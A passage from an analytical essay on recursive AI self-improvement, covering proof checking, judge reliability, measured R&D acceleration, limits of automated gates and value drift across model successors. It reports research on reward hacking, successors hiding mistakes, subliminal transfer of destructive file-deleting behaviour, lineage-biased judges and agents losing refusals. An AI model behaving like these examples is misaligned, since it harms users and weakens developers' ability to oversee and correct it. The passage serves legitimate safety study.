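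Wu and Raghunathan suggest that their method addresses a weakness common to many subjects. They got their science result by repeating the training on science problems, so it shows that the method works in two subjects but leaves open whether a judge trained on mathematics could have judged the science.

Transfer to harder work of the same kind looks more promising. The judge in *DeepSeekMath-V2* started with proofs that experts had scored and later labeled harder ones. In a multi-agent experiment by Lee and colleagues, training on research tasks also improved judging. That result is more encouraging about transfer between skills, but two stronger models supplied the standard of correctness. A direct test would train a judge only on checkable tasks, then compare its verdicts on essays or research proposals with those of experts who had not seen the judge's verdicts.

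### What a proof checker makes possible

Schaul's example of a sealed system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis now has a real counterpart. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released it as code for the proof checker Lean instead of as a paper. At 17 million lines, it is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

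A day later, Lean's users certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
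- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The proof checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, so hidden malicious code could not affect the outcome. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second, independently written program checked nearly 1.5 million declarations and found no errors. At that time, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still left thirteen hypotheses unproved. Mathematicians could be sure the proof was correct before they had worked out how to explain it.

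A system with a strong enough anchor can therefore go far beyond what people could check by reading, but it doesn't follow that a closed loop could do the same. Lean's verdicts did not come from Claude, Lean did not have to improve for the proof to succeed, and people had to vet the formal statement. A language model in Lean's place would have had an extreme version of the problem with long proofs. Even if it wrongly rejected only one sound declaration in a million, it would pass the whole correct proof only about 23% of the time.

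The proof is also a candidate, not a successor. Lean verified a theorem, which doesn't show that a model trained on its own judgments improves.

The example still gives optimists some support, because it shows that a process can rely on a lot of fallible judgment if it ends with a reliable check. Alpöge and Claude couldn't use Lean to test which lemmas or approaches were promising, so they had to use their own judgment. A bad choice could waste time, but it couldn't make a false theorem pass.

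### The minimum rate

Theory doesn't give one minimum rate of outside evidence for all loops. The mixing model of Zenil and colleagues requires no fixed share of outside data, but it has no judge, so we can't use it to work out how many labels a loop with a judge needs. Experiments have found amounts that were enough in particular cases. Shafayat and colleagues used correct answers to 1% of the problems to stop training in time, and Qi and colleagues used true answers in one round out of two. Neither result shows whether less would have been enough.

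The table gives rough estimates, from basic statistics, of how many labels each purpose needs. All rows assume random, independent labels. The last three also assume that the judges are right about 80% of the time, and require the margin of error on each judge's score, at 95% confidence, to be less than half the difference between their scores.

| What the labels have to reveal | Labels needed |
|---|---|
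| The judge accepts 94% of answers but only 20% are correct | About 10 |
| The judge accepts a kind of wrong answer that makes up 1% of the output | About 300 for a 95% chance of including one |
| A new judge is 4 points better | About 1,500 |
| A new judge is 2 points better | About 6,100 |
| A new judge is 1 point better | About 24,600 |

The first row matches the end of Zhou's experiment, where a handful of correct answers would have exposed the inflated pass rate. Confirming small improvements takes many more labels, because halving the improvement quadruples the number needed. If a loop's gains shrink from round to round, each new gain therefore takes more outside evidence to confirm, even if that evidence is a tiny fraction of the loop's training data. Testing both judges on the same examples reduces the number of labels needed, since only examples that exactly one judge gets right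 affect the comparison.

Labels are also more useful where the loop is uncertain, as in Zenil and colleagues' experiment with hidden rules, and Shao and colleagues sent experts some of the proofs that their automatic process couldn't settle. But a loop that gets labels only for uncertain cases will miss the errors its judge makes with confidence, so some of the labels have to go to answers that the judge confidently accepts. A loop that moves into a new kind of work also needs fresh labels there, because the old ones can't show how the judge performs on it.

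## What the dispute implies for doubts about an intelligence explosion

If a self-improving system keeps needing outside evidence, it is tempting to conclude that an intelligence explosion can't happen. As a list of premises, the sceptic's argument is:

1. An intelligence explosion requires AI systems to choose better successors without outside help.
2. Without outside help, their judgment of which successor is better has a ceiling.
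3. At that ceiling they can no longer tell improvements from other changes, so progress stalls.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) comes close to this argument. It compares a sealed self-improving system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and adds that progress on tasks a program can grade doesn't imply progress on the rest of what self-improvement needs.

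The argument works only if "outside help" means the same thing in its first two premises. In the explosion that Good imagined, machines design better machines without people. The results on ceilings instead concern loops that get no outside *evidence*. A laboratory with no human staff could still get evidence by training models, timing programs and counting failed tests, so it would not be a closed loop. The research on closed loops therefore doesn't establish the second premise if "outside help" means people, and the first premise is false if it means evidence.

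An explosion may not even require AI to work without people. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, raised a related objection to one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

### What AI research can measure

AI research has unusually good outside anchors. One is *prediction loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. People wrote the text, so the model can't influence the answer, and every word is in effect a labelled example. By the estimate in the previous section, confirming that a new judge is one point better can take about 24,600 labels. Paying experts to write that many is expensive, but taking them from existing text is very cheap, even if it requires more words because neighbouring ones aren't independent.

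Running code is another anchor. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company repeats with every new model. The model gets a program that trains a small AI system and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing any of the tests that the original program passed. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models means more than the figure of 52.

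The start-up Weco built a self-improvement loop on such measurements. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco published results on July 14, 2026 for AIDE², a system that spent eight days rewriting its own research agent's code without supervision. The rewritten agent beat a version that experts had tuned by hand for two years. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的* (2026), an overview on a Chinese technology site, reports that the system kept seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it had not seen. Hidden tests reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

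AIDE² is good evidence that a loop can improve an AI system for several rounds without a person approving each change. It is weak evidence for an explosion, because nobody has shown that the improved agent is better at producing the next improvement. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) reports that Weco claims only "Level 1" self-improvement and has not demonstrated the two levels above it. The loop also changed only the code around the language model.

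The usual anchors measure how well a system does a task but not how well it improves its successors, and this difference matters for the sceptic's argument. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that a coding agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, and instead rates agents by how well their descendants score. Those scores still come from outside tests, so the ability to improve successors has an anchor too, but a lab has to build the descendants before it can measure them.

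Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, raises a similar problem about prediction loss. He grants that agents can already lower the loss of a small model, but argues that a model with lower loss is often no more useful to the people who work with it. He thinks the best researchers excel at making many ideas work together, which no single metric captures.

A ceiling on unaided judgment therefore matters mainly for two kinds of judgment. One is choosing which research to pursue, before any experiment has produced a measurement. The other is assessing qualities that appear only after long use, such as whether a codebase stays easy to maintain or a model's advice turns out well months later.

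### How well models judge research plans

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the first kind of judgment. The researchers started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and kept 1,099 on which reviewers largely agreed. Reviewers had rated the methods of 641 as sound and those of 458 as unsound, and submissions with ratings in between were left out. The researchers used a language model to extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without its results, then asked twelve models whether the plan could properly test the hypothesis.

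On average, the models accepted 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. Prompting them more strictly, to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, cut acceptance of unsound proposals to 20% and of sound ones to 36%.

The table applies these rates to the benchmark's mix of proposals, 58% of which are sound. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Sound share of those accepted |
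|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 63% |
| Average of twelve models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | None accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 77% |

The standard prompt raises the share of sound proposals by only five points on average, so an automated lab that used one of these models as its first filter would still run most of the bad experiments. But the models' verdicts do carry some information about soundness. Under either prompt, the odds of being sound were more than three times as high for proposals Claude Opus 4.6 accepted as for those it rejected. The strict prompt made Claude a fairly useful filter, but it made GPT-5.4 reject every proposal. Choosing the better prompt for each model therefore requires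 a small amount of outside evidence, in the form of labelled proposals.

The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, including results, which might have influenced their view of the methods. Ho and colleagues therefore asked twelve machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same material the models saw. The models still accepted 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, and labs have released stronger models since the paper appeared in May 2026. The test also measures only whether an experiment is well designed, not whether it is worth running.

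Anthropic tested something closer to that second question. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude, between January and March 2026, in which the researcher had taken an unproductive direction. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

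The researcher was known to have chosen badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the model would beat researchers overall only if they chose badly more than two thirds of the time. The judge also had to guess how the model's suggestion would have turned out, because nobody had followed it, whereas the result of the researcher's choice was known. And with only 129 moments, chance could explain part of the rise from 51% to 64%.

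Agents did badly when they had to direct a whole project. In a study that Salvaggio describes, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, but not the papers themselves. The papers' human authors then graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. The researchers concluded that "agents can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses".

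All three tests found weak judgment. Evidence of a ceiling would be judgment that stopped improving while other abilities kept rising, and the only test that followed successive models found improvement. Anthropic's essay suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability", one at which models fail for a while and then succeed, as it says they did with humour and theory of mind. That is a reasonable guess, but people could demonstrate those abilities in huge numbers of examples. Records of good research decisions, with evidence of what the alternatives would have led to, are much rarer.

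A ceiling on this judgment would not necessarily stop progress either. Suppose one research idea in 20 works, and an experiment reliably shows whether it does. A lab that picks ideas at random runs an average of 20 experiments per success. A filter with the twelve models' average rates under the standard prompt would reduce this to about 16, and one with Claude Opus 4.6's rates under the strict prompt would reduce it to about 9. A lab with the poorer judge needs more experiments per success, but the experiments still show which ideas worked, and the lab keeps only those.

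The outlook is worse for qualities that experiments are slow to reveal, because a bad choice survives into the next version and affects later choices. Errors can then accumulate as they do in a closed loop. How much this matters for an explosion depends on how much of AI progress consists of such choices. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with developers scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Lambert thinks the hard part is getting the last few points of performance without damaging the model elsewhere, which takes judgment across many metrics at once.

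### How much AI has sped up research so far

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. People still chose the goals, and Anthropic says Claude still falls well short of skilled staff at deciding what to work on, in both engineering and research.

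Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from the code figures that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

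The best outside evidence on progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks ending in late October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

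METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives METR's estimates of the rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Rate of progress |
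|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speedup, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of it, although other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's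 help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a factor of two. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

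These results rule out the simplest version of the sceptic's view, in which weak judgment prevents AI from speeding up its own development at all. They don't test a self-directing loop, because people still set the research agenda. As Salvaggio points out, the results also come from benchmarks that a program can grade, so they measure acceleration where outside evidence is most plentiful.

METR found Claude Mythos Preview to be near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, warned that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. An automated lab would have to keep producing harder tests with trustworthy answers, or its measurements would stop distinguishing one successor from the next.

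### How testing time limits speed

A need for outside evidence can slow a process without limiting how far it eventually goes. Suppose a lab releases a new version every twelve weeks, and three of those weeks go to outside testing that nobody can speed up. If AI makes the other nine weeks of work ten times faster, the cycle shrinks to 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 weeks, so the lab moves 3.1 times as fast. Even if the other work took no time, the cycle would still last three weeks, and the lab would move four times as fast.

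This is *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing. If a fraction *t* of the original time can't be shortened and everything else becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ [*t* + (1 − *t*) ÷ *s*]

and the speedup can never exceed 1 ÷ *t*. In the example *t* is a quarter. The last column of the table assumes that every cycle makes the system 10% more capable on some scale.

| Speed of the other work | Length of cycle | Overall speedup | Capability after a year, starting from 1 |
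|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 weeks | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 times faster | 7.5 weeks | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 times faster | 3.9 weeks | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 times faster | 3.1 weeks | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Instant | 3 weeks | 4 | 5.2 |

Capability has no upper limit in any row. With a three-week cycle, it would multiply by 5.2 every year for as long as the gains lasted. But the growth rate stops rising once testing takes up the whole cycle, so growth that had been accelerating becomes steady and exponential. Growth that fast would still transform the world within a few years. Sceptics who rely on testing time are therefore arguing against runaway acceleration, and may be conceding very rapid progress.

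The limit of four also depends on the lab waiting for test results before it starts the next version. A lab can instead start building the next version while outsiders test the current one. Testing then delays the verdict on each version but not work on the next, and the lab loses only the work it has built on versions that turn out to be bad. Better models might also learn as much from one week of testing as their predecessors did from three, which would raise the limit. But testing could take longer as improvements get smaller and need more labels to detect. If it grew to six weeks, the process could never run more than twice as fast as the original cycle.

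Anthropic has already run into such limits. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, so the company now has another copy of Claude read every proposed change first. In a retrospective check, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chat service. Using a model as the reviewer removes the delay, but it may miss mistakes that the model writing the code is also prone to make.

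Checking can account for most of the cost as well as most of the time. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a long Chinese review of the field, describes an analysis called "RSI Tax", in which checking made up between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. At those shares, making everything except checking free would cut the total cost by only 6% to 25%. The analysis also found that a simple baseline used about two thirds fewer tokens, so some of the cost comes from how people currently design these loops.

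Some qualities can't be tested quickly. Anthropic concedes in its essay that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Similarly, to judge whether people will still trust its successor after a year of daily use, a system has to predict the answer or wait a year. A company in a race may choose to rely on the prediction. The sceptic's argument then fails as a forecast of speed, because the company has accepted an unverified successor instead of slowing down.

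### Scarce computing power is a separate argument

Many doubts about an intelligence explosion have nothing to do with judging. One is that AI research needs experiments, experiments need computing power, and chips and electricity take years to add, so automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for hardware. Anthropic treats this as one way the current trend could stall, and expects that if AI systems built their own successors, the pace would be "determined entirely by the availability of compute".

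This argument and the judging argument could each be right without the other. Even a perfect judge of finished models would have to wait for them to be trained, and a closed loop with unlimited computing power would still have its blind spots and would reach them sooner.

Better judgment makes scarce computing power go further by avoiding useless experiments. In the example where one idea in 20 works, a perfect judge of ideas would make each experiment 20 times as productive. This large gain comes only once. After that, the supply of computing power limits progress again, unless better ideas also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

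METR's assessment bears on the compute argument more than on the judging argument. If growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration, then software progress can speed up without a matching increase in hardware, at least to about twice its old rate. That doesn't show whether it could reach ten times the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see most of the reasons for METR's conclusion about the compute argument.

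### How much weight the judging argument can bear

Lambert's scepticism about an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on a hard ceiling. He lists three assumptions behind an explosion: the loop is closed, each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He accepts that models will become central to AI development but thinks "friction breaks down all the core assumptions". He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Weak judgment of research directions is one source of that friction, along with the systems' growing complexity and the tendency of large groups of agents to repeat themselves.

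The gaps between eight times the code, roughly four times the reported output and about twice the progress fit Lambert's account, although the three figures have different baselines, so one can't be divided by another. The doubling of progress fits less well, because on a linear trend the index would have kept its old slope. Lambert was writing in March 2026, before METR's measurement.

Among those who expect acceleration, Cotra (2026) gives the most explicit condition in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She writes that if each speedup feeds the next, simply extending the trend would bring superintelligence in a year or less. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz goes further and sees "no clear bottlenecks in the way",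 but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear.

The two camps therefore disagree about whether improvements compound, and the evidence that they do is thin. One year at double speed could be either a one-time gain or the start of continuing acceleration. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. They find no demonstration yet of reliably accelerating self-improvement, and count independent validation among the main constraints.

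The judging argument is a good reason to doubt that acceleration will compound evenly. It has little force where improvements can be judged by loss, benchmarks or running the code, and progress there could go well beyond human ability, as AlphaZero's did in chess, where the rules determine who wins. It has more force where a lab must choose between research programmes that take months to produce results, since models currently make such choices poorly and have few records to learn from. Someone who put the chance of an explosion at 50% on other grounds might reasonably lower it a little because of this argument, and should lower their estimate of its speed rather more. Concluding that an explosion can't happen would require evidence that judgment of research directions stops improving at about its present level, and that good measurements of results can't make up for that limit.

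## Whether values can drift unnoticed from one successor to the next

A lab can time a program, run its tests or measure prediction loss, and get results that don't depend on the opinions of the models being improved. It has few such checks on what a model aims at or treats as acceptable. Suppose the lab accepts any successor that solves more coding problems than its predecessor. A successor that codes better but hides its mistakes slightly more often will pass, and the test will do nothing to restore the lost honesty. An improvement loop can therefore check ability against outside measurements without checking values at all. Even Schaul, who is optimistic about sealed systems, names gradual misalignment as one of their limits.

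Researchers studying self-improvement have mostly not examined whether values can drift unnoticed from one successor to the next. Chen and colleagues point out that their classification takes each system's objective as given. It covers what a system improves and who checks the improvement, but not whether the objective is still the right one. They think the safety stakes are highest in closed loops that also change their own evaluators.

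### How small losses add up

Suppose a company values a model's habit of pointing out errors in its own work, and each successor does this at 99% of its predecessor's rate. After fifty successors, the rate is about 60% of the original (0.99⁵⁰). The table starts with a model that points out 90% of its errors.

| Successor | Errors pointed out | Loss since the predecessor | Loss since the original |
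|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 89.1% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 5th | 85.6% | 0.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 10th | 81.4% | 0.8 points | 8.6 points |
| 25th | 70.0% | 0.7 points | 20.0 points |
| 50th | 54.5% | 0.6 points | 35.5 points |

If the company tests each version on 500 cases, two equally honest versions can easily differ by 3 or 4 points by chance. Comparing each version with its predecessor would therefore miss a real loss of less than one point. If the company compared each version with the original instead, the accumulated loss would begin to show around the fifth successor and be obvious by the tenth.

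The calculation assumes that every step changes the rate in the same direction. If each successor were equally likely to gain 1% or lose 1%, fifty steps would typically move the rate by only about 7%. Large drift requires a consistent bias, which selection can introduce. For example, a model that admits fewer errors may look more competent to its judge and so be selected slightly more often.

The comparison also needs a fixed measure. If each version judges the next, the standard can change along with the behaviour, as it did for the judge that began rejecting nearly every reply after retraining on its own verdicts. The fortieth version might rate the forty-first as pointing out 90% of its errors because both have stopped counting certain things as errors.

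### What no automated gate can guarantee

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a limit on gates that work without people. They treat an agent as a computer program, and a gate as another program that always finishes and answers yes or no. A candidate's true score may depend on anything it would ever do. Ideally, a gate would have two properties:

- *Soundness.* It accepts a candidate only if the candidate's true score is higher than the current agent's.
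- *Completeness.* It accepts every candidate of which that is true.

No gate can have both for all possible programs. For the proof, let a program's true score be 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let the score be 0 otherwise. The current agent *p* outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate *q* contains a copy of the gate. It runs the gate on the question of whether *q* should replace *p*, then does one of two things:

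- If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0. It scores no better than *p*, so the gate has accepted a candidate that is not an improvement.
- If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1. It scores better than *p*, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The argument works for any true score that depends only on what a program does, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another.

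Adding randomness or secrecy to the gate doesn't solve the problem. A gate that makes random choices and is wrong at most a third of the time can't exist either, because an ordinary program could replace it by working through all its possible coin flips and taking the majority verdict. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to find but doesn't remove it. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person.

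Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs. The theorem also rules out only gates that are both sound and complete. A gate can still be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is sound because it requires a proof of each improvement, but for a score like the one above it must miss infinitely many real improvements.

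The guarantees return if the gate tests only limited behaviour. If each candidate has a time limit and the number of candidates is fixed, the gate can run them all and pick one with a higher *tested* score, if there is one. The troublesome candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the entire gate within its own time limit, and the gate takes longer than that.

Repeated updates can raise the tested score while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs in which this happens at every update. With ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly for the test's time limit. Each update makes one of the slow answers fast and another one wrong.

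| Version | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that works perfectly by the tested score accepts all five updates. Comparing the last version with the original on the same test wouldn't reveal the loss, because the score rose from 0 to 5. The loss shows only with a longer time limit. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest periodically rerunning the evaluation with a larger budget, but leave open how fast drift could grow if the system adapted to that schedule.

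The example concerns skill, but the slow answers could stand for any good behaviour that a test doesn't observe, such as honesty when nobody is checking. A loop whose judge has blind spots is worse in one respect, because the judge doesn't prevent the true score from falling below the tested score. The timed test never passes a wrong answer, so the true score can't fall below the tested score, and this chain can go no further than 5.

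These are worst-case results and don't predict how often drift happens in real systems, which experiments would have to measure. The first proof builds a candidate specifically to defeat the gate, and Moser and colleagues chose the programs in the chain by hand. They say their impossibility theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Successors often train on text that earlier models wrote, and a trait can pass through text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They then discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on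 the rest. In one setting, training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

The effect is fragile, though. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. It was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they tested the student without the standing instruction used in training. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect. But Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation holds for those models.

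Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested the transfer of actions instead of favourite animals. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for harmless jobs such as producing reports. They threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "purge", and trained students on the rest. They then tested the students on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the students could delete things or choose a milder action. For comparison, they trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks with a reversible action in place of each deletion.

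| Model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | Chose a destructive action first | Destroyed something when actions took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The students' ordinary abilities hardly changed. They scored 73.2% on school mathematics, compared with 70.4% for the original model, and 65.7% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 68.4%. A gate that tested only those abilities would probably have accepted them. A second model that audited the training plans for destructive intent removed one of 1,200, and the students trained on the rest were no safer.

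The 35.5% figure is an average of three students, whose individual rates were 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so the effect might be weaker when a developer trains all of a model's weights. They made the teacher destructive on purpose, so the experiment tests whether students inherit such a trait and leaves open how it would arise. They could not identify what carried the trait to the students. It may have been the filter itself, since the choice of which plans to keep can convey information that no single plan contains.

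### Judges that favour related models

An inherited trait is harder to catch if the judge shares it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. The three models then judged contests between the students. If GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above the average of the two. The bias score for a pair of judges is the average of each judge's excess for its own student.

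| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

The second row is the closest to a succession of models. One model was trained on the judge's answers, and a second was trained on the first model's answers. The judge's bias toward the second model was nearly as large as its bias toward a direct student.

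GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, paired as judges, scored close to zero for bias, at −0.1% and 1.7% for the two kinds of student. Both judges could still be biased, because the score measures only how much they disagree. Two judges that favoured the same students equally would also score zero.

The judges were no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, so recognition probably didn't cause the bias. They seem to have favoured a writing style they shared with their students. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. These results show that a judge from the same lineage isn't an independent check, but they concern style rather than values and don't show that any student's aims changed. Outside evidence also helped. Adjusting a judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut another measure of bias,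 based on human verdicts, from 17.8 to 7.3.

### Safety lost as a side effect

Drift can also start without a bad teacher. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran existing self-improvement methods for their intended purpose and tested safety before and after. They call the harm they found "misevolution".

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software repairs for three rounds and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. Adding these summaries to its prompt reduced the share of harmful code requests it refused from 99.4% to 54.4%, even though the model's weights never changed. In another experiment, a program spent 20 iterations searching for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems. The best arrangement wrote three solutions and combined or chose among them. This looked harmless, but it tended to pick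 the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Safety declined gradually in some cases and suddenly in others. When small models trained for 200 steps on coding tasks they had written themselves, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell throughout, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. A simulated customer-service agent was stable for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and recorded the lesson that refunds earn good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Comparing each successor with its predecessor could catch a sudden collapse but would probably miss a slow decline.

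Each fix the researchers tried reversed only about a quarter of the drop in refusals. Telling the coding agent to treat its summaries as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, and a safety reminder raised the rearranged system's rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

This is the most direct evidence that a loop can gain ability while losing a value its developers wanted to keep. Still, refusing harmful requests is only one value, and a model may stop refusing because its memory crowds out earlier training, without acquiring any new aim. The losses were also easy to find, since the researchers only had to compare each system with its starting point on a standard safety test. The succession arithmetic shows why such a comparison with a fixed original is needed.

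### A model that considers its own training

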